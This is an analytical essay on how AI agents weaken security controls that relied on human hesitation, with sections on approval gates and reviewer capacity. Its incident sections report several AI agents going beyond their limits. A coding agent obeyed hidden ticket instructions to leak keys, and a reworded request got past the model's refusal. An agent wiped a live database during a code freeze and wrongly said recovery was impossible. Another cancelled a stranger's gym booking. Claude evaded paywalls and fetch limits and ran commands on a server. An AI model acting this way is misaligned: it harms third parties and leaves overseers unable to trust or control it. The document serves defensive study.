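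This loss can be abrupt. A speed limit with fines discourages some drivers and not others, and weaker enforcement increases speeding gradually. According to Surden, a latent constraint tends to be all or nothing, because behaviour that was too difficult for almost everyone becomes easy for everyone at once. He compares the change to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature voted on it. People also have little reason to look for such constraints beforehand. Policymakers rarely ask what is preventing an unwanted behaviour as long as something is, and the same is probably true of security teams. If no clerk had ever compiled a dossier on the chief executive, the company had no occasion to find out whether a rule or tedium was the reason.

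The CIO.com article extends this idea in two ways. Surden mostly described obstacles that made it harder for outsiders to get information, whereas the article is about employees who already have permission. His latent constraints also include delay and effort, but not an employee's sense that a request looks wrong. The historical parallel therefore supports the claim about delay and effort better than the claim about doubt.

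Ohm and Frankle suggest a way to replace the friction that technology has removed. In one of their examples, a stranger photographs a passer-by and uses facial recognition to find out her name. They propose that the law could require every such service to wait, for instance, four minutes before answering, as if its server were on Mars. The wait would frustrate a stalker but hardly trouble someone sorting holiday photographs. Regulators could lengthen it for other threats, to seventeen minutes or even eight hours. One stock exchange, IEX, already delays all orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which reduces the advantage of the fastest traders.

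Such a delay helps only if something useful happens during it, such as the passer-by walking away or other traders' prices catching up. If an agent waits four minutes before each query and nobody looks at the queries in the meantime, the delay slows the agent and adds little security. Surden adds that latent constraints block harmless and even valuable conduct along with harmful conduct. He suggests that policymakers decide which behaviour they want to prevent and write a new rule against it, instead of rebuilding the whole obstacle.

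### The argument in four premises

An action chain is a sequence of actions whose combined effect can differ from that of any single step. With that term, the argument from friction comes down to four premises:

1. Most security controls check one request at a time and leave the choice and order of requests to the actor.
2. People slow or stop some harmful action chains.
3. Agents slow or stop fewer of them.
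4. Nothing else makes up for the difference.

If all four premises are true, the same controls protect less when an agent does the work than when a person did it. The premises don't establish how much less, since they would be true whether people and agents differ a little or a lot in how often they stop.

Access permissions largely apply to each request separately. An order system that receives a search from the clerk's account checks whether the account may search, and normally ignores the eleven searches before it. According to the CIO.com article, identity controls also assess access separately for each resource and system. But banks have long scored card payments against a customer's recent spending, and some companies raise an alert when an account downloads far more than usual. Most businesses in the official UK survey, however, did not monitor what their users did, so they left the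 actor to choose what to do next.

### Two cases from finance

The best-known example of a person stopping a harmful chain of actions is the theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, in February 2016. Attackers used the bank's credentials on SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders worth about $951 million. The credentials were valid, so the messages looked genuine. The New York Fed carried out five orders, worth $101 million. One of these was a $20 million transfer to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. According to Reuters, staff at Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, noticed that the sender had spelled "foundation" as "fandation" and asked Bangladesh Bank about it, which then stopped the transfer.

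The payment was stopped because somebody found the misspelled word odd and asked about it, not because of a rule against misspelling. The friction argument depends on this kind of doubt. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and the thieves laundered most of it through casinos.

The larger saving in the same case depended more on software and luck. Reuters later reported that most of the remaining orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and that "Jupiter" was also the name of a company on a sanctions list. An automatic screen flagged the word, the New York Fed's staff examined the orders more closely, and about $850 million stayed in the account. A control meant for another purpose therefore stopped far more money than the clerk's query, although it too led people to ask questions.

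Knight Capital, a US trading firm, shows what can happen when nobody is in a position to hesitate. On 1 August 2012 it began using new order-routing software, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code switched on a disused function, which kept sending orders without detecting that the market had already filled them. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, Knight sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

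A human trader who had bought the requested shares would have noticed long before repeating the purchase a thousand times. Knight's staff realised that something was wrong, but the process ran much faster than they could diagnose it. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

The two cases show that human hesitation can stop a chain of actions after every formal check has passed, and that a fast process can do great damage before anyone has time to hesitate. They are not a fair comparison, because one was a theft and the other a software fault. People at the New York Fed had also let five fraudulent payments through.

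### A twelve-step model

A tendency to stop that is too weak to notice at any one step could still end nearly half of long harmful chains. As an invented example, suppose a chain has 12 steps and a person has a 5% chance of stopping at each one. If the steps are independent, she has a 0.95¹², or about 54%, chance of completing all 12, so she stops the chain about 46% of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of stopping at each step would stop the chain only 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, of the time.

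In practice, the steps are not independent, mainly because people differ. Suppose that half the staff never stop and the other half have a 10% chance of stopping at each step. The average is still 5%, but the share of chains stopped falls to ½ × (1 − 0.9¹²), or about 36%. In a more extreme case, 5% of employees question everything and stop at the first step, while the other 95% question nothing. The average at each step is again 5%, but employees stop only 5% of chains, however long.

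*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) provides some evidence of such differences. In the browser game it describes, 7% of players approved every command and 35% caught every threat.

The steps also affect one another. If a manager has told the clerk that the job is urgent, she has weaker doubts at all 12 steps. After finishing ten, she may carry on because she has already put in the work. But suspicion can also build up, so that the seventh odd request alarms her when the first did not. Without knowing how the steps are related, we can say only that between 5% and 60% of chains are stopped. The share is 5% if the same people object at every step, and 60% (12 × 5%) if no two objections fall on the same chain.

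The model also shows why doubt has to be selective. If people stopped at 5% of all steps, they would abandon nearly half of their legitimate twelve-step tasks, and no company could work that way. The 5% rate therefore has to apply only to harmful chains, with a far lower rate for ordinary ones. A replacement for doubt would also have to distinguish between the two, which is much harder to build than a delay.

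The volume of work may matter more than any of this. With the figures above, 54% of harmful chains succeed when people do the work and 89% when agents do, or about 1.6 times as many. If agents also make the work so quick and easy that the company runs ten times as many chains, with the same small proportion harmful, the number of harmful chains that succeed rises about sixteenfold. Most of that increase comes from removing the effort and delay that used to limit how much anyone attempted, and giving agents human-like doubts would not restore those limits.

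### How much agents hesitate

The CIO.com article says that agentic AI "removes all of that", meaning human latency and second thoughts. This is nearly true of effort, since an agent does not get bored with repetitive work, though it costs money to run. But the claim goes too far about doubt, because developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model can ask its user about an instruction that looks strange. An agent also need not become less attentive at the end of the week, and it may check a payment against the written policy more thoroughly than a tired clerk would.

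That caution is least dependable when someone is trying to defeat it. The article cites an assessment that OpenAI published in March 2026, in which an attack disguised as a routine human resources email succeeded 50% of the time with all of the company's defences active. Without a test of people on the same email, it is unclear whether they would have done better.

Copies of one model may also pause at the same points. If an email fools one clerk in an office of fifty, the next clerk may still question it, as staff at Deutsche Bank questioned a payment that others had let through. Fifty agents that run on the same model with the same instructions are more likely to fail together. Their situation is similar to the extreme case in the twelve-step model, where more steps or reviewers add almost no protection.

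The premise that agents stop fewer harmful chains is therefore safe for delay and effort, and plausible but unproven for doubt.

### Whether other controls make up the loss

The claim that nothing compensates for the loss of human friction is about what companies have done so far, and it could stop being true. In its guidance on agent security for businesses, OpenAI says that developers are extending many existing frameworks and protocols to limit an agent's access to what a task requires, enforce those limits before harm occurs, and let people review or stop riskier activity. An organisation with all of these controls might be better protected than when it relied on clerks. In surveys, however, only a minority of respondents reported each kind of automatic enforcement, so the claim probably still holds for most organisations.

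Companies that hope to make up for lost human hesitation by correcting the agent afterwards may find this difficult, as a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) suggests. Tallam gave an agent a written self-description that favoured careful answers, replaced it with one that favoured quick and decisive ones, and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick, decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

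The experiment used five tasks and one family of models, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It is still relevant to delay, because the longer a company takes to intervene, the more memories the agent has stored under the wrong instructions. Tallam counts slow intervention as a separate risk. The CIO.com article describes a similar pilot, in which every logged step was within policy but the agent's behaviour had not returned to what it was before.

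### Objections

Many security professionals would object that people are a poor safeguard because they fall for fraudulent emails and some are dishonest. The Bangladesh Bank theft supports this objection. US prosecutors said that the attackers had emailed bank employees as a fictitious job applicant, and that several of the bank's computers had tried to download the supposed CV. Fear can also make people comply with a fraudulent request. A junior accountant who receives an urgent payment order in the chief executive's name may be more afraid of querying it than of paying.

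The friction argument still holds despite this objection, because it requires only that people stop some harmful chains of actions that agents would complete. But the objection does limit its scope. A dishonest employee feels no doubt, and little fear if she expects to get away with it. Only effort and delay hinder her, and she can reduce both with a script. Friction mostly protected against mistakes, temptation and outsiders who needed an employee's help.

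A more serious objection is that companies have run scripts and service accounts for decades with no person in the loop to hesitate. Payroll programs, for example, pay thousands of people overnight. If the absence of hesitation were so dangerous, these programs should have caused the same trouble long ago. The CIO.com article is also wrong to find an accidental safeguard in "every process", because these automated processes never had one.

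The usual reply to the comparison with scripts is that a script follows fixed steps. TechRadar's *Why cybersecurity must evolve for the age of AI agents* states the older assumption as "systems follow defined rules". Because the steps of a payroll program were known before it ran, its programmer could hesitate while writing it, and a colleague could object when reviewing or testing it. An agent chooses its steps during the task, after the programmer and the reviewer have finished their work. The argument about human friction therefore still holds, but only for work in which people used to choose the next step.

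Automated trading offers a second reply, since software that acted without hesitation did cause trouble there, and regulators responded with explicit limits to replace the trader's second thoughts. In 2010, after a sudden crash in US share prices, exchanges began to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far too fast. The same year, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct market access to have automatic checks that rejected orders that exceeded set financial limits or appeared to be mistakes. Knight Capital was already subject to this rule when its software failed. The SEC found that Knight's checks were inadequate and fined it $12 million.

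Cisco Talos' *Agentic AI security* calls the unpredictability of agents "not a new challenge" and treats it as a task for ordinary threat modelling, in which an organisation lists what an agent could do, estimates the risks and decides how to reduce them. This is consistent with the friction argument, but the list may be incomplete because analysts usually start from the controls on record, which do not include a clerk's reluctance. Analysts can account for friction if they also ask why employees with the same access have not already caused such harm.

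Human slowness also hampers defenders. The Bangladesh Bank thieves struck as the weekend began in Dhaka, and when the bank tried to stop the payments the following Monday, the receiving bank in Manila was closed for the Lunar New Year. Attackers have meanwhile become faster. The median time between an intruder's first access and the handover to a second group of attackers fell from eight hours to 22 seconds, according to a finding by Google's security firm Mandiant cited by SiliconANGLE. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud told the outlet that humans alone can no longer defend against attacks at that speed. A company that slowed everything down to add friction would also slow its own response to an attack.

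Nobody has measured how much harm friction prevented, and that objection has no good answer yet. Incident reports record harmful chains of actions that succeeded and, occasionally, ones that a named person stopped. They don't record the clerk who grows uneasy and closes the window, or the analyst who never starts because the work looks tedious. The famous rescues are the cases people happened to remember, so they provide little evidence of how often hesitation works.

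Researchers could measure at least part of it. They could give the same realistic tasks to employees and to agents with the same permissions, plant a harmful chain in a few of the tasks, and record who stops, at which step and why. The harmless tasks would show how often each group stops without cause. This trial would measure doubt and some of the effort, though employees who know they are in a study may be more alert. For now, the 5% in the twelve-step model could just as easily be 0.5%, in which case friction would have stopped about 6% of harmful chains instead of 46%.

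## Chains of permitted actions that end in harm

An agent can produce a result that nobody would have allowed, even when the rules allowed every action in its log. Most access controls check each request without regard to earlier ones, so if they allow ten requests individually, they also allow all ten together, in any order.

The same permitted actions can be harmless in one order and harmful in another. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records and to email outside addresses. If it sends an email before reading a record, nothing confidential leaves the company, but if it reads the record first, it can include the contents in the email.

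### The mosaic effect

In other chains, the harm comes from combining pieces of information that are each harmless or permitted but together reveal something sensitive. This is the mosaic effect, an idea from intelligence analysis. For example, a payroll system might hide individual salaries but show the total for any group. An employee asks for the total for a team of ten, which is £520,000, and then for the nine who joined before this year, which is £470,000. The difference, £50,000, is the newcomer's salary, although neither query broke the rule.

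*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the problem in agents to this old database problem, but cautions that the remedies do not transfer directly. A database can refuse a query that overlaps too much with an earlier one, or add small random errors to its totals. An agent combines tickets, messages and documents written in ordinary language, which have no totals to add errors to.

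*The security assumption agentic AI just broke*, the CIO.com article behind the friction argument, cites a December 2025 paper on harmful combinations of permitted actions without naming it. The paper is almost certainly *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* by Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025). In its opening example, a user asks an assistant to process his weekly expenses. The assistant's tools return a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in his calendar, a contact card showing that his lunch companion recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. Although nobody has attacked the assistant or asked it about the user's career, it infers that he may be looking for another job and says so in the report to his manager.

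Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks of this kind from invented data. Let *I* be the user's instruction, *O* the set of tool results and *S* the sensitive conclusion. Each task had to meet three conditions:

1. *S* is sensitive, for instance a health problem or a debt.
2. No single result in *O*, read together with *I*, supports *S* with high confidence.
3. Some subset of *O* with at least two results does support *S*.

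An agent could also complete every task without mentioning *S*. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and in 88.6% of them the final answer stated or clearly implied *S*.

The agents disclosed the conclusion in 78.7% of tasks when it needed two results and in 93.4% when it needed five. In the twelve-step model of human friction, by contrast, a longer chain gives a person more chances to stop. The comparison is loose because the agents received all the results at once in the main test. When two of the models received the results one after another, they still disclosed the conclusion in 85.5% of tasks.

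Narrower permissions hardly helped. Each task offered six tools and required between two and five of them. Removing the unnecessary tools lowered the disclosure rate for the same two models only from 85.9% to 85.5%. Each remaining tool returned something the task required along with a fragment of the secret, so an administrator could not have removed it without breaking the task. Written instructions helped somewhat more. When four models reasoned before answering and were instructed to include only what the task required, they disclosed the conclusion in 69.8% of tasks, down from 81.4%. Extra training cut one model's rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set.

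Every task contained a trap, so these percentages do not measure how often agents leak secrets in offices. Qiao and colleagues also did not give the tasks to people. A human assistant could easily make the same inference about the lunch, but would probably have the tact to leave it out of an expense report. The friction argument depends on that guess, which remains untested.

The CIO.com article also overstates the gap in research. It says the paper found that over 90% of privacy research covers only single-step leakage. Qiao and colleagues were citing someone else's review, which found that 92% of the literature concerned memorised training data or direct leakage in chat. The article adds that no existing evaluation of agents covers inference across several tools. Qiao and colleagues claim nearly the same, but in their own comparison they credit an earlier study with testing combined leakage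 among several agents.

### A policy that remembers past access

A control can assess a sequence of actions only if it keeps a record of the earlier ones. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes such a control for financial firms, where an analyst who advises one company must not see confidential information about its competitors. The policy groups files by company, and companies by line of business. An analyst may open any company's files at first, but opening one company's files blocks access to its competitors' files.

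Their example has three companies: Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. If an ordinary permission list lets an analyst open all three companies' files, the analyst can open them in any order. Under the Chinese Wall, whether the analyst can open a company's files depends on which files they have already opened.

| Requests in order | Ordinary permission list | Chinese Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company-A, Bank-A, Oil Company-B | Allow, allow, allow | Allow, allow, refuse |
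| Oil Company-B, Bank-A, Oil Company-A | Allow, allow, allow | Allow, allow, refuse |
| Bank-A, Oil Company-A, Bank-A again | Allow, allow, allow | Allow, allow, allow |

*Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) restates the rule in modern notation. Let *N* be the record of who has opened what, ds(*o*) the company that file *o* concerns, and coi(*o*) that company's line of business. Analyst *s* may read *o* if, for every file *o*′ with (*s*, *o*′) in *N*, either ds(*o*′) = ds(*o*) or coi(*o*′) ≠ coi(*o*). In the first row of the table, the third request fails because the analyst has already opened a file about a different company in the same line of business.

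An administrator could partly achieve this by barring the analyst from Oil Company-B from the start, but the analyst could then no longer choose between the oil companies. A fixed list of permissions would also be hard to change safely. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's client. The manager can't tell from the analyst's permissions whether she has already opened a competitor's files, and would need the record of past access to know whether the change is safe.

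Information can also get around the wall through a shared file. If one analyst reads about Oil Company-A and writes what she learned into Bank-A's files, a colleague who works on Oil Company-B and Bank-A can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore let analysts write to a company's files only if they have read no confidential material about any other company. As Capozucca and colleagues point out, an analyst who opens a second company's files loses the right to write to the first. Under this rule, an agent that had read a customer's record could no longer write to most other places. Enforcing the rule takes a lot of computation, because the system has to check every write against the whole access history, and one established Unix implementation leaves it out.

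The system has to keep a single access history for each person. Brewer and Nash warn that if it keeps a separate history for each program a person runs, the person could open one competitor's files through one program and another competitor's through a second. A clerk with two agents could do this without meaning to, so the system would have to merge the agents' histories with each other and with the clerk's own.

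The Chinese Wall works well for conflicts that somebody can list beforehand, such as those between two oil companies, but the mosaic effect often involves combinations that nobody has thought of. Brewer and Nash assumed that firms could disguise company data well enough to share it, and deliberately left the problem of inference aside. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests several research directions for addressing that problem, including labels that travel with data, limits on the number of queries, and human approval for sensitive conclusions.

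### Agents that approve or influence other agents

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviews of individual permissions miss the power agents have over each other's decisions. An agent that cannot open a confidential file may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, or supply the evidence a third agent uses to decide. A record of what each agent has read does not show this influence either.

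Parisel's method starts with a map of possible influence. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The systems they use must also be far enough apart in the organisation for the connection to matter. The distance between two systems is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth in the organisation's hierarchy of the lowest unit that contains both, and *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Systems that only the top level has in common are therefore the furthest apart. The company sets a threshold, θ, above or at which it draws the arrow.

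The company then compares the arrows with the approvals each agent can give. One warning sign is an agent that approves access for another agent it can also influence, because the two together hold authority that neither should have alone. Another is an agent that influences whoever approves its own request.

Parisel gives an invented example of the second pattern. A requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue and releases or withholds what the first agent requested. The most distant relevant systems are a market-risk report in finance and a deployment policy in engineering. Both departments belong to the operations division, at depth 1, and the multiplier is 1.75, so *d* = 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. The company's limit for any single agent is 0.5, so each agent passes its individual review. But θ is also 0.21875, which is just enough to draw the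 arrow. The pair therefore fails, because the requesting agent can influence the decision on its own request.

This is a useful extension of separation of duties. Without it, a company might count two agents as independent when one writes everything the other reads. But Parisel has not tested the method on a real organisation. The method ignores time and the order of actions, so it cannot detect a harmful chain as it unfolds. It also assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it. A company would need other controls for both problems.

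### An attacker's instructions: the support ticket

An agent can also do harm by using its authority for the wrong person. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), took the term from what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

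The user had no right to alter the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler, which drew authority from both the company and the user and could not keep the two apart. He proposed replacing file names with references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so the user could pass on only permissions he already had. The problem is worse for an agent because the text it reads can change what it tries to do as well as which file it uses.

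The security company Zenity demonstrated a modern confused deputy at the Black Hat USA conference in August 2025. According to *The security assumption agentic AI just broke*, the chain began when an outsider emailed a company's support address, which anyone may do. The help desk software turned the email into a ticket and copied it to the developers' task tracker through a connection the company had set up for that purpose. A developer's coding agent, which had access to the tracker, read the ticket. Hidden instructions in the ticket then led the agent to collect and disclose passwords and access keys that it could read in the developer's files.

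A developer reading the ticket would probably have paused at a request for secret keys in an ordinary customer complaint, although people fall for well-disguised requests too. The agent's model refused when the researchers asked for the keys directly, but complied when they described the same material differently.

The demonstration is credible evidence that the attack was possible. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the method and identifies Cursor as the affected product. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* confirms that the presentation took place and lists several other products that Zenity said were vulnerable. However, Zenity sells protection for agents, and a staged attack does not show how often criminals succeed with such attacks.

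This case only weakly supports the friction argument. The CIO.com article attributes the damage entirely to what the agent was authorised to access. Slowing the agent down would not have stopped it from disclosing the keys, but denying it read access to them would have, however badly the ticket misled it.

### The agent's own mistake: the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. According to his posts, the agent saw query results that appeared empty and ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him he could not recover the data, but he restored it.

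The agent was allowed to read the database and to run commands that changed it. The second permission made the deletion possible, and the freeze did not remove that permission because the freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. The user had forbidden the last step even though the software allowed it, so in that respect this was not a chain of permitted actions.

The deletion is well established, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it, called it unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between test and live databases. Its cause is less certain. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, and many news reports repeated the word, but a model's later explanation is more generated text and is poor evidence of what caused the action.

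Experienced people make the same mistake, although many engineers would have stopped before running such a command during a freeze. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, was trying to repair a database late in the evening when he deleted the live copy instead of the spare. By GitLab's account, he noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes were left. Both cases mainly show that an actor who needed to work on a test or spare copy could also destroy the live one.

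### A badly bounded goal

Some agents do harm while competently pursuing a legitimate goal because nobody has told them clearly enough which methods are unacceptable. They have not received a malicious instruction or misunderstood a command. In TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, a co-founder of Token Security imagines an agent that is told to cut cloud-computing costs and does so by deleting backups and audit logs. The example does not justify the headline, because a simple rule against deleting backups would stop this agent.

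**The reconstructed reorganisation** is harder to prevent with such a rule. The test in the CIO.com article used an IT-support agent that had permission to read support tickets, policy documents and the staff directory, and to draft replies but not send them. To handle a routine request for access to a system, the agent read the ticket system, looked up the relevant procedures and used the directory to decide where the request should go. Within two hours, it had pieced together a reorganisation that nobody involved in the request had clearance to discuss.

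The article does not list the fragments, but they might include several requests that mention an unfamiliar team, a procedure with a new approver, and a manager whose staff have moved in the directory. A support worker needed only the name of the person who could approve the request and would probably have stopped after finding it, mainly because reading more tickets would have taken effort without helping to finish the job. The worker might have had doubts later, on realising what the fragments meant. However, employees often guess at reorganisations from this kind of evidence, sometimes because they enjoy it.

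This is the purest example of the mosaic effect among the incidents, and also the least documented. The only evidence is one tester's account, with no named company, no transcript and no indication of how far the tester steered the agent. Qiao and colleagues found the same behaviour in experiments with six models, which makes the outcome plausible but does not confirm that it happened here.

**The gym booking** has more sources, though most of them repeat one news report. On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book a popular fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the agent first found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. It later found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger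 from a waiting list.

Andrew was fourth on that list. Axios reports that he asked the agent to move him up, but in the ABC News passage reproduced in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), he asked whether it was possible. In the second version, the agent treated a question as an instruction. It reported that it had tested the flaw on the person in first place and that Andrew was now third. When he asked it to reverse the change, it could not. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent explained the technical obstacles.

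Andrew's account gave the agent permission to make bookings and join waiting lists, but not to cancel a stranger's place. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software never checked whether a reservation belonged to the customer who cancelled it. The agent was therefore technically able to cancel the stranger's place, even though Andrew had no authority over it to pass on.

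Friction would have held most people back. Few gym customers would take the trouble to study how a booking system handles requests, and most of those who found the flaw would hesitate to try it on a stranger. If the story is accurate, it is therefore good evidence that human friction plays a part in security. The published messages come from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products and so has some interest in a striking story. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) issued advice the next day that attributes the facts to ABC News and classes the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended.

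**Claude's workarounds** come from a company's account of its own model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
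- It used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool with which it fetched web pages.

In most of these cases, Claude met an obstacle during a task and worked around it instead of stopping. It relied on its general access to the web, which covered opening pages and arguably filling in public forms, but not running commands on someone else's server or avoiding a fee. The link-shortening cases come closest to a harmful chain of permitted steps, because a request to a link-shortening service is ordinary and only the combination of steps gets around the limit.

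A person would probably have paused at the obstacle. An employee asked for payment or a token knows that she may need to ask somebody, and she may also worry about being caught. This friction isn't fully dependable, because plenty of people look for a way around a paywall, but hardly any of them would run commands on a stranger's server to finish a routine task. The wrongly submitted form fits the pattern less well and may have been a simple mistake.

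Anthropic had direct access to the records and little reason to invent embarrassing behaviour, so its account deserves more trust than the gym story. But it withheld many details and the names of the organisations, some of them US government agencies, which makes the cases hard for outsiders to check. A collection of incidents also leaves out the cases where a model met a restriction and stopped, so it cannot show how often Claude does so. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

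### Missing hesitation or excessive access

Two questions help to show whether a case supports the friction argument. The first is whether tighter limits on access would have prevented the harm, even if the agent had kept its speed and persistence. If so, the agent had at least too much access. The second is whether a person with the same access would have stopped. If the answer to both is yes, a lack of hesitation may also have contributed.

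| Case | Would tighter limits have prevented it? | Would a person have stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Probably not, because the job seems to have needed all three sources | Probably, for lack of any reason to read on |
| Support ticket | Yes, if the agent could not read the keys | Probably, on seeing the request |
| Deleted database | Yes, if the agent could not change live data | Perhaps, though engineers make the same mistake |
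| Gym booking | Yes, if the system checked who owned a reservation | Very probably |
| Claude's workarounds | Mostly, if the limits had been harder to evade | Varies from a paywall to a server |

Only the reorganisation fully fits the friction argument, because the agent had permission for every step and a person would probably have stopped anyway. It also has the least evidence. The gym booking and Claude's workarounds support a narrower claim, that agents sometimes continue where most people would hesitate, but in both cases the agent took steps that nobody had authorised and the systems failed to block them. The deleted database mainly shows that the agent had too much access.

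The support ticket case is harder to classify because the coding agent could ask the developer to approve each step, and someone had to switch that off. Zenity's demonstration assumed the agent was in a mode that let it act without asking. The approval step is a deliberate pause, but it helps only if the developer reads the request before agreeing to it.

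## Human approval of agent actions

A company that can no longer rely on a clerk's hesitation can install an approval gate, which makes its agent wait until the clerk or another designated reviewer approves an action. The gate deliberately restores a pause that used to happen incidentally when people did the work. Software enforces the pause reliably, but reviewers can catch a bad request only if they read it, understand it and are willing to refuse it.

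### How an approval gate works

Someone has to decide in advance whether an agent needs human approval for a given action, such as emailing a customer her records, and products differ widely in what they require. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions and opened Gmail without asking for approval.

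When the gate stops the agent, the reviewer sees a prompt. A basic prompt describes only the next step, so it can hide the harm in a chain of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The user then sees a prompt to approve sending report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing on the screen shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

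Some approval gates let the reviewer do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With "user confirmation", the reviewer approves or rejects the proposed action. With "return of control", the reviewer can change the action's details or add information before it runs.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a denial. The alternative may be safer, or it may have the same effect as the denied action. At Anthropic, for example, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the company's agent Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A refusal therefore has to cover the effect, such as sending the report outside the company, and not just one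 command.

A true gate blocks an action unless the reviewer approves it. Some forms of supervision instead treat silence as approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised a web agent by watching a recording of its work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as an objection. With a live agent that works faster than a person reads, this rule would amount to having no gate.

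The company also has to choose who may approve. The clerk who gave the agent its task knows what she meant, but she also wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a reviewer who has the expertise to judge the output and does not benefit from approving it. For the customer's records, that might be the privacy officer. The officer's approval should apply only to the document and recipient she saw. If either changes before the agent sends the email, Hossain and colleagues propose that the system check again.

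### How many reviewers a gate needs

Okta, a company that sells identity management, uses an invented workload to argue that human approval cannot keep up with agents. It assumes that a company's agents perform 5,000 operations a minute and that 5 in every 10,000 need review:

5,000 × 5/10,000 = 2.5 requests a minute, or 3,600 a day.

If a careful review takes two minutes, a day's requests take 120 hours to review. Five reviewers would have to be working at all times, and the queue would still keep growing because requests arrive unevenly. With six on duty, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of a little over a minute. Keeping six people on duty all week takes 1,008 hours of work, or about 25 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

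This is expensive but possible for a large company, and the result depends almost entirely on Okta's assumptions. Okta took the 5,000 operations a minute from model providers' rate limits, so the figure reflects what providers permit rather than what agents typically do. It gives no source for the 5 in 10,000. As a rough check, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Anthropic's own model to estimate that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents were irreversible, which is 16 times Okta's share. At 5,000 operations a minute, reviewing all the irreversible ones would occupy 80 people at once. But an agent that makes 60 calls an hour would need a review only about once every two hours.

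Hiring more reviewers solves the problem only if each one stays alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and compares a system that sends her five requests a day with one that sends 500. The second system can be less safe, because she has stopped reading by the time a dangerous request arrives. This is a simulation, so it shows only that the effect follows if reviewers tire as the model assumes.

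### Evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who have seen many approval requests to approve more without reading them. Researchers studied similar behaviour long before companies used AI agents. In a 2013 field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates but only a third of Firefox's. Hossain and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. They add that few phone users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app.

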